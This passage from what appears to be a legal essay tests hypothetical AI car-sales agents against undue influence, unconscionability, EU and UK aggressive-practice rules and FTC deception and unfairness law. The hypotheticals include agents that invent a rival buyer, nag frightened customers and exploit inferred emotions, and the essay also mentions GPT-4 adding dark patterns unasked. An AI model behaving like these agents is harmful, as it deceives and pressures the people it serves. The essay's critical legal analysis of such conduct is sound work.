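Chief Justice Gleeson said that unequal bargaining power is not in itself a special disadvantage. Many contracts, perhaps most, involve it, and good conscience doesn't require the stronger side to give up its advantage. He also said that the landlords could lawfully have refused to renew the lease, so it would be strange if the law punished them for renewing it on a condition. The same reasoning applies to Version A. The dealer doesn't have to sell Maya a car, let alone at a discount, and she is better off paying 11,400 euros than having no car on Monday.

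*Berbatis* only partly matches Maya's case, because the couple were business people with legal advice and Maya is a consumer on her own. The appeal court also pointed out that the trial judge had not found that the emotional strain caused the couple to give up their claims. A customer who could prove that link would have a better argument, but she would have to separate the effect of her fear from the effect of her deadline.

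The statute for consumer sales is broader. It bans conduct that is unconscionable "in all the circumstances", and judges may consider bargaining strength, pressure, unfair tactics and what the goods would cost elsewhere. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Lux Distributors Pty Ltd* (2013), the Federal Court of Australia applied it to vacuum cleaner sales to three women aged 82, 89 and 93. Lux had phoned to offer a free maintenance check and then sent a salesman.

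Margaret Baird, 89, had said on the phone that she was not going to buy a new machine. The salesman tested her old one, fetched a new one from his car, unpacked it and demonstrated it. He stayed for an hour and a half and never bullied her. By the end she felt it would be too hard for him to pack everything up again, and she agreed to pay $2,270.

The trial judge thought such conduct "quite benign". The appeal judges held that it was unconscionable, and that "ingratiating solicitude" can make a polite person feel obliged to buy just as bullying can. A ten-day right to cancel did not excuse it. Lux later had to pay $370,000 in penalties, according to the ACCC's *Lux ordered to pay $370,000 penalty for unconscionable conduct*. A sale can be unconscionable even when the sum is small. The ACCC's *Federal Court finds Lux acted unconscionably in door to door vacuum sale* reports an earlier case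 in which the machine cost $949.

This is the most useful decision for a customer facing a friendly, patient sales agent. But the judges relied heavily on the trick that got the salesmen through the door, and said that similar selling might not be unconscionable in some circumstances. Maya, by contrast, went to a car dealer's chat to buy a car. Her case would be closer to Mrs Baird's if the dealer had offered a free breakdown advice service that gradually turned into a sales pitch. Even then, she might feel less obliged to buy, because no one would have to pack up equipment if she declined.

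### The Dutch rule on abuse of circumstances

Article 3:44 of the Dutch Civil Code fits Maya's complaint more directly. It lets a person annul a contract for abuse of circumstances. The other party must have known, or should have understood, that special circumstances such as necessity, dependence, rashness, an abnormal mental state or inexperience were leading that person to agree. It must also have encouraged the contract when what it knew or should have understood ought to have stopped it.

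Article 3:54 sets no minimum loss. It also lets a court adjust the contract to remove the disadvantage instead of annulling it, so Maya could in principle keep the car and get some money back. The German rule on exploiting a person's predicament is much stricter about price. It requires a clear disproportion between what each side gives, and courts usually look for a price of around twice the value.

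"Necessity" fits someone who will lose her job without a car. But the dealer must also have had a reason to hold back, and selling a car to someone who badly needs one normally helps her. Maya would have to argue that knowing about her need should have stopped the dealer from charging her more than other customers. The article's wording would allow a Dutch court to accept that argument, but the court probably wouldn't do so for a price difference of less than 6%.

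### Verdicts on the three versions

| Rule | A: withheld discount | B: invented rival | C: repeated warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American undue influence | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible if the pressure was long and hard |
| English undue influence | Very unlikely | Possible | Unlikely without a relationship of trust |
| American unconscionability | Very unlikely | Unlikely at a normal price | Possible if the same cover is much cheaper elsewhere |
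| Australian unconscionability | Unlikely | Fairly likely under the consumer statute | Possible |
| Dutch abuse of circumstances | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |

Maya would probably lose on Version A everywhere, because the agent neither pressures nor deceives her. She may not even learn that other customers got a discount.

Version B is Maya's best case because of the lie, so in English law she would do better to claim misrepresentation, which an article in New Law Journal defines as a false statement by one party or its agent that induces the other party to enter a contract. Fraud in American law is a little harder to prove because the elements listed in *Odorizzi* include resulting damage, which Maya may be unable to show if the lie didn't change the price she paid.

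The outcome in Version C depends on details the story leaves out. If the agent brings up breakdowns three times in ten minutes and Maya says yes, that is ordinary selling, much like the dress. But if she refuses six times over two hours, the agent returns to the subject each time, and she finally types "fine, just add it", her case begins to resemble that of the hospital patient who signed to end the interview. It would also help her if the agent had hidden that she could add the warranty later. True warnings are not a complete defence, because undue influence doesn't require a false statement. But the court in *Odorizzi* noted that judges rarely take a bargain away from someone who persuaded without misrepresenting anything.

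### Whether tailored pressure is different in kind

Some legal scholars think these doctrines target the wrong sort of pressure. De Mari Casareto dal Verme (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Neuroscience and Emotional Data*, explains that under Italian law, mistake requires a false belief, fraud requires trickery and duress requires a threat of serious harm. Software that plays on a buyer's emotions may involve none of these. Faraoni, in a thesis on English and Italian law, finds the same gap and traces part of it to the rule that a person's motive for making a contract is irrelevant. Faraoni argues that if AI can create the motive, courts should take it into account and treat the resulting contract as invalid. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* notes that the question is especially pressing in the UK, where the EU's ban on certain manipulative AI doesn't apply.

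Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, wants to extend undue influence to all manipulation in contracts, because digital techniques exploit psychological weaknesses that everyone has. Boyle (2024), in *Undoing Undue Influence*, would drop the vulnerability requirement because the requirement makes judges' decisions too subjective. Either change would help Maya, because she could focus on what the dealer did without having to prove that she was vulnerable.

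There is a good argument that tailoring matters, because the seven signs describe crude pressure that would shake almost anybody, such as a crowd at the door in the middle of the night. An agent that knows which worry moves a particular customer can be gentle and brief, and may overcome her judgment without producing any of the signs. The principle in *Odorizzi* would cover this, since ordinary pressure on a susceptible person can be undue. But the customer would lack the usual evidence, especially if the agent was good at tailoring.

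But good salespeople have always adapted to the customer, and a rule against persuasion that works too well is hard to limit. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) objects to the EU's rules for online platforms because a ban on "manipulation" can also cover truthful, very persuasive offers that regulators think people should decline. Version C could be such an offer if Maya would still want the warranty after thinking it over calmly.

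The claim of a difference in kind also assumes that agents can find and use an individual's weak point, which nobody has yet shown in real sales. Anxiety cost the students in Brooks and Schweitzer's experiment some money, but they were far from losing their free will. For now, treating tailoring as evidence seems more sensible than making it a separate ground for undoing contracts. If the dealer's records show that the agent brought up breakdowns because Maya was frightened, a court could reason as the judges did about the widow and ask the dealer to explain the timing.

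A broader doctrine still wouldn't get many of these cases into court. Few people will sue over 600 euros, and an agent that overcharges each of 10,000 customers by 300 euros might never be sued by any of them. All three women in the Lux case had already got their money back when the judges ruled, but the case went ahead because a regulator had brought it.

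## Rules against high-pressure selling

Consumer law deals with high-pressure selling in two main ways. It can ban the pressure, which helps only if somebody can prove what the seller did. Regulators can act against a seller on behalf of thousands of customers at once, without waiting for any of them to sue. The law can also give buyers time to withdraw from the deal, which requires no proof but helps only those who act before the time runs out.

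### The European test for aggressive selling

The main European ban on high-pressure selling is in the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. It blacklists some practices as always unfair and treats others as unfair if they are misleading or aggressive. A general clause in Article 5 also covers conduct that falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care an honest trader would take, and is likely to distort consumers' decisions.

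Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it meets three conditions:

1. The trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence.
2. This significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, or is likely to.
3. As a result, the consumer takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken, or is likely to.

In the third condition, a "decision" includes the terms on which somebody buys. Maya could therefore meet it by showing that she would probably have paid less or left out the warranty, even if she would still have bought the car.

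Nobody threatens or abuses Maya, so her case depends mostly on undue influence. Article 2(j) defines this as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Unlike the English contract doctrine, Article 2(j) does not presume undue influence from a relationship of trust.

Article 9 lists the factors that courts and regulators must consider, including the timing, location, nature and persistence of the practice, threatening or abusive language, and obstacles to cancelling or switching. The factor closest to emotional exploitation is the trader's use of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" to influence the consumer's decision. The trader must know about the circumstance, and it must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

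A dead car and a job at risk are specific enough, and Maya typed the deadline herself, so the dealer can hardly deny knowing about it. Whether the dealer knows about her fear in Version C is less clear, because she may never mention it and the software only estimates it. In the earlier worked example, one flagged message raised the estimated probability that she was worried to 57%, and it is doubtful that a dealer "knows" something its software rates as only slightly more likely than not.

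It is harder to show that Maya's situation is grave enough to impair her judgement. Losing a job is serious, but her judgement may be sound. If the car saves her job, buying it for 11,400 euros is sensible even though the price is bad. She could still have a case, because Article 9 lists factors to weigh and a practice can be aggressive without involving all of them.

A court can also order a trader to stop high-pressure selling without proof of loss, intention or negligence. The order could therefore cover a dealership whose AI agent learned from sales results to press frightened customers, even if nobody at the dealership told it to.

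### Whether knowing a customer's fear is a position of power

A dealer that can read Maya's mood might have power over her. *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on similar British rules, gives this idea some support. The CMA says that a trader's power may come from expertise about the product, from the consumer's unfamiliarity with technology, or from the consumer's circumstances, such as owing the trader money. If expertise about cars can give a dealer power over Maya, knowledge about her presumably can too.

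Knowing how a customer feels does little to help a car dealer if the customer can easily buy the same car elsewhere. In one of the CMA's examples, a mechanic does more work than the customer agreed to and won't return the car until the customer pays for all the work. The mechanic has power over the customer because he has the car, whether or not he knows how the customer feels.

In Versions A and B, the dealer's power comes mainly from Maya's deadline, and inferring her emotions makes that power easier to use. In Version C, she could easily do without the warranty this weekend, so most of the agent's power may come from knowing which fear to exploit. Treating that knowledge as a position of power seems reasonable, though it stretches the usual meaning of the phrase.

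Even if a court agreed, Maya would still have to show that the dealer used its power to apply pressure.

### Where pressure begins

The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as pressure in a 2019 case about the telecoms company Orange Polska. Customers had to decide whether to sign a contract while the courier who delivered it waited. According to *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), a commentary on the judgment, the Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, even if a customer had no time to study the documents. It would be aggressive only if the trader also did something that would make the customer uncomfortable or confuse their thinking.

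The Court gave the example of a courier who tells customers that if they delay, they will get worse terms later or risk a contractual penalty or the suspension of their service. Another example was a courier who says his employer will give him a bad assessment if the customer doesn't sign. Influence can be "undue" even if it is otherwise lawful, but the trader must actively use pressure to force the customer's will.

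This weakens Maya's case in Version A, because the agent quotes a price and waits. Her employer set the deadline, and the dealer only benefits from it. She could argue that the dealer turns the deadline into pressure by refusing to lower the price, but by that reasoning any firm price would pressure a customer in a hurry, even a price that is the same for everybody.

The agent in Version B acts much like the courier who warns against delay, since it tells Maya that she will lose the car if she waits. The Court's example doesn't depend on the warning being false, so a genuine discount that expires in ten minutes could also be part of an aggressive practice, especially if the agent offers it because it has detected that the customer is panicking.

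In Version C, even true warnings can be aggressive, because Article 8 concerns pressure rather than accuracy. If Maya refuses the warranty and the agent keeps bringing up breakdowns, its persistence counts against the dealer, and the messages start to look designed to make her uncomfortable. *ECJ in Orange Polska* criticises the Court for not explaining how much pressure a consumer should be able to withstand, which a judge would need to know in Version C.

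### False deadlines and the blacklist

Most of these questions don't arise for practices on the UCPD's blacklist, which are unfair whatever their effect on the average consumer. Entry 7 bans falsely stating that a product or particular terms will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision and deprive people of enough time to choose.

The invented rival in Version B fits this entry quite well, because the agent is in effect telling Maya that the car will be gone at five o'clock. The dealer's best defence is that the period from midnight to five in the afternoon, about 17 hours, is neither "very limited" nor too short for an informed choice. The British version leaves out "very", which weakens the first half of that defence.

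Other entries come close to Maya's case without quite fitting it:

- Entry 18 covers inaccurate information about the market or the product's availability, but only if the trader intends it to get the consumer to accept worse than normal market conditions. It would apply to Version B if the agent also charged an inflated price.
- Entry 12 covers inaccurate claims about risks to the personal security of consumers or their families. It could apply if the agent exaggerated the danger of being stranded at night, but not to the true warnings in Version C.
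- Entry 26 covers persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media. Maya opened the chat herself, so the entry fits better if the agent keeps texting her about the warranty for weeks after she has said no.
- Entry 30 stops traders from explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. Its authors presumably weren't thinking of a chatbot that tells a customer it will be switched off if it misses its sales target.

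### The average consumer and a bad hour

For practices not on its blacklist, the UCPD's usual test is the effect on an imaginary average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This test makes the law more predictable for traders, who can't know every customer's weaknesses. It works less well for an emotion-reading agent, which is designed to detect how a particular customer differs from the average.

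Under Article 5, the judge instead considers the average member of a specific group if a practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions and the trader could reasonably foresee this. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. None of these three reasons applies to Maya, who is a capable adult having a terrible week.

She might have a stronger argument under another part of Article 5, which uses the average member of a group as the standard when the trader directs a practice at that group. If the dealer's software labels some customers "urgent" and treats them differently, the dealer is arguably directing a practice at urgent customers, though whether a label inside a seller's software can define a group is an open question. A judge who accepted the argument would ask how a typical customer in a hurry reacts to an invented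 rival or a tenth warning about breakdowns. The argument would help her less in Version A, where the missing element is pressure.

The legal standard of the average consumer now also makes slightly more allowance for human limitations. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice considered an Italian lender that offered personal loans together with insurance for unrelated events, such as health problems. Customers signed both contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority thought the presentation made it seem compulsory and fined the lender 4.7 million euros for an aggressive practice.

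The Court accepted that cognitive biases can affect even a reasonably observant consumer. But *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) explains that someone must still show that the practice would materially distort that consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. The Court also held that presenting two products together in this way does not by itself involve pressure, although it may be misleading. A case based on Version C is therefore harder to win if the agent does no more than offer the warranty while Maya is thinking about breakdowns.

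The Court's adviser in the case would have gone further. In *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, Emiliou (2024) argued that the average consumer may be unable to act rationally in some situations, such as when buying products that people tend to buy under emotional stress, and that presentation deserves particular weight when the consumer is under economic pressure. Such opinions don't bind the Court, but a judge could use this one to assume an average consumer as worried as Maya.

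Some scholars want to stop treating vulnerable people as a special group. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe the argument that vulnerability is universal and matters particularly online, because sellers there can detect, amplify or even create it. Brooks and Schweitzer's anxiety experiments support part of this argument, but the effects were moderate and sometimes brief, so they don't show that anxious people can't make informed decisions.

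The main objection to protecting temporarily vulnerable customers is that everybody is vulnerable at some point, so traders would have to treat all customers as vulnerable all the time or guess who is vulnerable at a given moment. One answer is to protect these customers only when the trader has detected their vulnerability or could easily have done so. A trader that infers customers' emotions would then have stricter duties than one that doesn't. That seems fair if the trader uses the information to sell, but it could also discourage traders from detecting distress in order to help.

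### Britain's broader rules

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has replaced the United Kingdom's version of the UCPD for practices from 6 April 2025. It keeps the European definition of undue influence but changes the rest of the test in ways that help Maya.

The Act recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable. The CMA's examples include mourning, divorce and job loss. Someone about to lose their job is in a similar position. Courts and regulators must also consider whether a practice exploits "any vulnerability of a consumer". The Act doesn't repeat the UCPD's conditions that the trader must know about the circumstance and that the circumstance must be serious enough to impair judgement.

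This makes Version C considerably stronger in Britain than in the EU. In a similar example from the CMA, staff at a funeral director press a bereaved relative to buy a more expensive coffin to avoid bringing "shame" on the family. Version A is still weak, because the British definition also requires pressure from the dealer.

The rules also cover traders who buy from consumers, so a British dealer's agent would have to follow them when making a buy-back offer like Quinn's. They apply too when a customer tries to cancel a contract. The CMA gives the example of a retailer that makes customers click repeatedly to cancel and shows them unnecessary warnings about the risks of leaving. An agent whose operator is paid for each cancellation it prevents could easily do the same in conversation.

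The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, published the same day, the CMA says an agent is likely to be acting unlawfully if it steers, pressures or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests.

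Read generously, "steers" could include Version A. But the guidance doesn't change the Act, and the worked examples in the guidance are about marketing, refunds, customer questions and price comparison. None involves an agent that haggles or infers emotions.

### Debt collectors

Rules against pressure are more detailed for debt collection. The UCPD applies because the Court of Justice treats collecting a consumer debt as a commercial practice, according to a summary of the *Gelvora* case by TELFA, an alliance of law firms. The CMA's examples of aggressive practices include contacting debtors late at night and threatening to send bailiffs over unenforceable debts. A collector who breaks these rules may face a penalty, but the customer still owes any legitimate debt.

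In the United States, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans harassment by outside debt collectors. Under the regulation that implements it, a collector who calls someone about a debt more than seven times in seven days is presumed to be breaking the law. This limit is easy to program into an AI caller and to check from phone records. But it doesn't cover what the software says, so an agent could comply with it and still exploit a debtor's fear in a single call.

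### Time to withdraw

A buyer who has a right to withdraw from a contract doesn't have to prove pressure or vulnerability. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, people who buy at a distance, such as online or by phone, usually have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The CMA describes a similar 14-day right in Britain. The federal Cooling-Off Rule in the United States gives buyers three business days, but it applies mainly to door-to-door sales.

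| | EU right of withdrawal | US Cooling-Off Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 14 days, counted from delivery for goods | Midnight on the third business day after the sale |
| Main coverage | Distance sales and sales away from business premises | Sales at the buyer's home and at temporary locations |
| Exclusions relevant to a car | Cars made to the buyer's own specifications | Sales made entirely online or by phone, and sales at a dealership |
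| Maya buys entirely in the chat | She can normally withdraw | She cannot |
| Maya chats, then signs at the dealership | She normally cannot withdraw | She cannot |

After the same midnight conversation, Maya can have 14 days to reconsider in the EU but none under the US federal rule, although individual states can give buyers more rights. Even in the EU, the dealer can avoid the 14-day period by having its agent settle everything in the chat except the contract, then asking her to come in and sign when she may feel that she has already decided.

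If Maya withdrew from the contract, she would normally have to pay to return the car. She would also owe the dealer for any value it lost because she used it more than she needed to check it. Driving it to work for ten days probably goes beyond that.

### What a waiting period repairs

A cooling-off period helps most when the emotion behind a purchase fades. In Version C, Maya may regret buying the 900-euro warranty by the next morning. If she bought it in the chat as a separate contract, she can usually cancel it within 14 days and keep the car, without having to show that the agent frightened her. Different rules apply if the warranty is legally insurance.

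Her need for a car doesn't pass in the same way, but a right to withdraw still helps her in Versions A and B. It gives her back some of the outside option she lacked at midnight, because once she has a car to drive to work on Monday, she is no longer in such a hurry. Suppose she paid 11,400 euros and finds the same model elsewhere for 10,800. She can buy that one and then return the first. If transport and lost value cost her 250 euros, she still saves 350. She might not even have to return the first car, because the dealer may prefer to refund part of the price.

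This depends on her looking for and finding the cheaper car, and on having enough money to pay for both cars until the refund arrives, which someone close to losing her job may not have. In Version A, she doesn't know that the agent gave other customers a discount, so she may see no reason to compare prices again within the 14 days. In Version B, she can withdraw without proving that the rival buyer was imaginary, but she may not want to, because she may feel lucky to have got the car first.

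A customer who does nothing after a purchase keeps what she bought. In *Compass Banca*, the Italian authority wanted seven days between signing the loan and signing the insurance, so that customers who did nothing after taking the loan would end up without insurance. The lender offered instead to ask customers after seven days whether they still wanted the policy, and not to charge them for that week. The authority thought this was not enough.

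The Court held that under the UCPD a regulator can't impose such a gap on traders in general, but can order one for a trader that has used an unfair practice, if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. A compulsory seven-day wait before buying the car would leave Maya without it on Monday, when she needs it. If a regulator ordered the wait only for the warranty, she could drive the car home at once and decide on the warranty a week later.

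## Dark patterns, deception and unfairness

The dispute in *Compass Banca* was about how a lender presented a choice. Sellers can also steer customers on websites and apps with dark patterns, the kind of design that GPT-4 added to shopping pages without being asked. One example is false urgency, such as a countdown clock that restarts when it reaches zero. Another is a guilt-laden refusal, where a customer can only decline by clicking something like "No, I don't care about my safety". A third is nagging, where a request comes back each time the customer dismisses it.

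All three work in a chat too. The agent in Version B creates false urgency, the agent in Version C nags, and either could make Maya feel guilty for hesitating. The EU addresses manipulative interfaces in its Digital Services Act and in a proposed Digital Fairness Act. The United States has no general federal statute on them, so regulators mostly use older bans on deceptive and unfair practices, plus a newer ban on abusive practices in consumer finance.

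### How much a manipulative screen can change

The best-known experiments are in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. In the first, the researchers told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, then let them accept or decline it. Participants believed their own money was at stake, though nobody had to pay, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

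The control group got a plain choice. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a recommended "accept" button and loaded reasons for refusing. A third group saw aggressive ones, including extra screens that people had to sit through before they could decline. Slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy agency give the results:

| Group | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing |
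|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

If 11% of all participants would have accepted when given a plain choice, then about 31 of every 42 people who accepted under the aggressive design would otherwise have refused. An individual's record doesn't show whether that person was among the 31 or the 11. The gap between the two columns also implies that roughly one person in eight left during the aggressive screens. Those screens made people angry, but the mild ones did not, so a seller that wants repeat customers has a reason to prefer mild pressure. A chat agent could go further and ease off only with customers who start to sound annoyed.

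The second experiment tested tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best, and loaded language worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act at once did not increase sales. This suggests the dealer's tactic in Version B may not work, although Maya, unlike the people in the experiment, has a deadline of her own. In both experiments, the plan's price had little effect on sales once dark patterns were in use, which is worrying for anyone buying or selling a 900-euro warranty. But an unfamiliar plan with a small monthly fee is easier to accept by mistake than a car.

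### When the design is a conversation

Deception by an AI sales agent is harder to investigate than a misleading screen. An investigator can photograph the screen, show it to a judge and test it on a thousand people, but an agent writes each message afresh, so no two customers see quite the same thing. An inspector who poses as a calm shopper may never see what the agent does to a frightened one.

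Reading the dealer's chats helps, but an inspector must read many to find rare behaviour. If an agent nags 1% of its customers, 100 randomly chosen chats have only a 63% chance of including one where it does. The inspector needs about 300 for a 95% chance. Even then, a single nagging chat could be an accident, unlike a countdown clock on every page.

The dealer's instructions, the list of offers the agent may make, and the results that training rewarded are the same for every customer and shape each conversation, and an investigator with legal powers can demand them. In Version A, the rule that withholds discounts from customers in a hurry works like a misleading button. If an agent instead learned from sales results to withhold these discounts, there would be no such rule to find, so the investigator would have to compare how it treated many customers.

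Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns partly by what designers knowingly do, but an agent may pick up a tactic in training that nobody knowingly designed. The American federal tests avoid this difficulty because they depend mainly on the likely effect on customers, not on the seller's intentions.

### Deception, including by leaving things out

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. The commission, usually called the FTC, is the main federal consumer protection agency, and consumers can't sue under the Act themselves. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) listed three elements:

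1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

Version B meets all three requirements. The agent states something false, a reasonable customer cannot check it, and the FTC presumes that a seller's express claims are material. The FTC also treats materiality and injury as the same thing, so Maya is injured if she would have chosen differently without the lie, even if the price stayed the same. This makes the case easier than a fraud claim in which she has to prove a loss.

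In Version A, the dealer's only possible deception is not mentioning the discount. An omission is deceptive when it makes a claim misleading or leaves a reasonable but false expectation uncorrected. But the FTC says that "not all omissions are deceptive", even if the missing information would have helped. For the dealer's silence to be deceptive, Maya would need to reasonably expect that everyone gets the same price. Shoppers probably expect that in a supermarket, but few people expect it at a car dealer.

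Version A could become illegal if Maya asks whether there is any discount on the car and the agent says no. That would be a false statement about price, which the FTC presumes to be material. "This is the best we can do" is less clear, because the FTC generally ignores boasts that ordinary customers don't take seriously. To keep Version A legal, a dealer has to make sure its agent never falsely denies that a discount is available, which an agent instructed to protect the margin might well do.

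True statements can also deceive when together they create a false impression. The FTC looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", an approach that suits a long chat. Suppose one car in ten like Maya's needs a 3,000-euro repair during the warranty, an average of 300 euros per car. If the agent in Version C mentions the 3,000 euros ten times but never the one-in-ten chance, a reasonable customer may conclude that a breakdown is likely, and the FTC could call that deceptive. If the agent states the repair cost and the odds once and then keeps asking whether she is sure, the case for deception mostly disappears, though she may be just as frightened.

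Under the FTC's test, as under the UCPD's, a practice aimed at a particular group is judged by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. The FTC's examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who are very different from consumers in a mood that lasts one evening.

### Unfairness in three parts

A practice can be unfair even if it deceives nobody. The FTC (1980) set out the test for unfairness in a letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote it into the FTC Act. The injury to consumers must be substantial, consumers must not be reasonably able to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

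| Element | A: withheld discount | B: invented rival | C: repeated warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury | Up to 600 euros | Perhaps none, if the lie changed only her timing | Up to 900 euros, less what the cover is worth to her |
| Not reasonably avoidable | Disputed | Likely, because she can't check whether the rival exists | Doubtful at first, stronger as the pressure continues |
| Not outweighed by benefits | Depends on the price without the detector | Yes, because an invented rival helps no customer | Depends on how useful the warnings are |

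Six hundred euros is more than a trivial harm, and the FTC can also count a small harm to many people as substantial. The FTC has said that emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, though it left room for extreme cases and pointed to the ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. Maya's distress therefore matters legally mainly because it cost her money.

The comparison with benefits can be hard to predict. In the earlier example, half of the buyers were pressed for time. The detector raised the price for most of them from 10,800 to 11,400 euros, lowered it for nobody and drove away some calm buyers, so a regulator would find no benefit to customers in that case.

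Now suppose that 80% of the people who enquire are pressed. Without a detector, the dealer would charge everyone 11,400 euros, because a 1,400-euro profit on 80% of enquiries averages 1,120 euros per enquiry, while selling to everyone at 10,800 euros would average 800. With a detector that is right 80% of the time, the dealer offers 10,800 euros to buyers classified as calm and 11,400 to the rest, which raises the average profit to 1,152 euros. Nobody pays more than they would without the detector, one in five pressed buyers saves 600 euros, and four in five calm buyers get a car they would otherwise have gone without.

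The rule harms customers as a group in the first case and helps them in the second, though the rule, the software and Maya's bill of 11,400 euros could be the same in both. An FTC lawyer would need the dealer's sales data to tell which case applied. Anyone who finds Version A equally wrong in both cases is objecting to something other than a net loss to consumers, which this test doesn't cover.

In Version C, accurate facts about breakdowns are a benefit, at least the first time the agent gives them. The FTC has relied on free-speech rulings to confirm that restricting advertising can stop people from making informed choices. It would therefore have a stronger case against the tenth repetition of those facts than against mentioning breakdowns at all.

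The FTC's examples of unfair pressure are much cruder than anything in Maya's chat. One seller's servicemen took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. A dance studio used teams of salesmen who would not let customers leave without signing. The FTC also mentioned undue influence over "highly susceptible" buyers, such as cancer patients sold fake cures, but said it would apply this idea only to practices that are close to coercion and do significant harm. The earlier two-hour version of the warranty pitch might meet that standard, but the ten-minute one almost certainly would not.

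### Could Maya have avoided the loss?

In Version A, the dealer would argue that Maya could have avoided the loss but didn't try. She saw the full price before agreeing to it, and she could easily have checked other dealers' prices online or asked for a discount. The FTC normally expects people to survey the alternatives. The dealer would add that all sellers keep their lowest acceptable price secret, so if not knowing that price made a loss unavoidable, every negotiated sale above it would be suspect.

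Maya can answer that people only take precautions against things they know about. If she had known that the agent was looking for signs of urgency, she could have left out the sentence about Monday. If the dealer had told her "we don't discount this car for customers in a hurry", she would have looked elsewhere or bargained. The FTC's statement lists withholding critical price information among the practices that can stop people from choosing freely. It covers a seller that "takes advantage of" an obstacle as well as one that creates it, so it doesn't matter that her employer set the deadline. A way of avoiding the harm doesn't count if it is too expensive to be practical, and a week of comparing cars may be too expensive for someone who must be at work on Monday.

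The identity theft experiment also helps her somewhat. Everyone in it could decline, and many more people accepted when the screens made declining unpleasant. A formal chance to say no is therefore weak evidence that people could reasonably have avoided a purchase. But those screens made it harder to decline, while the agent in Version A only quotes a price.

The two sides are partly arguing about different losses. Maya could have avoided paying more than the going rate by checking it, but she didn't know the agent was using her urgency, so she couldn't have avoided the extra amount she paid as a result. The FTC's statement is about people's ability to make their own purchasing decisions, which fits the first loss better. For a common model with prices widely posted online, a judge would probably side with the dealer. Maya's argument is much stronger for a one-off used car or an individually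 priced loan, where the customer has no going rate to look up.

### Abusive practices, and who can act against a dealer

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress added a third ban for consumer finance, on abusive practices. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a practice as abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a term of a financial product. A practice is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act for them.

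The second of these three vulnerabilities is the closest federal law comes to describing Maya. The ban doesn't cover an ordinary cash purchase of a car, but it can cover a car loan. Suppose she borrows the money and the agent quotes her a higher interest rate because she is in a hurry.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created to enforce these rules, once read the ban on abusive practices broadly. Its 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* didn't require regulators to prove substantial injury or show that the company had caused the customer's weakness. Under it, customers could be unable to protect their interests if the necessary steps were impractical or unknown to them. One way to judge whether a company's advantage was unreasonable was to ask if the company would have gained it without the customer's weakness.

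On that reading, the loan form of Version A looks abusive. Maya doesn't know that she needs to hide her urgency, and the dealer earns the extra interest only because she doesn't know this. Whether she could have shopped around still matters, but the bureau would not also have to prove a substantial loss. In Version B, the bureau could simply charge deception. In Version C, if the loan also paid for the warranty, the bureau could argue that the agent exploited her misunderstanding of the cost or risk. In any version, if the agent had promised to find her the best loan, the bureau could also argue that it exploited her trust.

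However, the CFPB withdrew the policy statement in May 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). The withdrawal did not change Congress's definition, so a court could still adopt the broad reading, but a regulator can no longer cite the bureau's official view to support it.

The CFPB also has no authority over most car dealers, because the U.S. Code excludes those that mainly sell, lease and service vehicles. The main relevant exception is for dealers that lend to customers directly and don't routinely pass the contracts to an outside finance company. If Maya's dealer arranges her loan through an unrelated lender, as many do, the CFPB can't act against the dealer. The FTC can, but only for deception or unfairness, because the FTC Act doesn't ban abusive practices.

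States can also enforce the federal ban, but it is disputed whether they can enforce it against dealers. In 2022 the CFPB said that the exclusion for dealers limits only the bureau and generally not the states. It reversed itself in 2025, writing that this was "not the best interpretation" of the law. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Rescission of CFPB's 2022 Interpretive Rule* (2025), the bureau now thinks that states face the same limits as it does. A state that disagreed could still sue a dealer and let a judge decide.

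The ban fits debt collection better than car sales, partly because the exclusion for car dealers wouldn't apply. The withdrawn policy statement singled out debt collectors because debtors don't choose them and can't switch to another one. An AI caller that detected a debtor's panic and used it to obtain an unaffordable payment plan would be taking advantage of someone with no alternative.

### What the Amazon Prime case tested

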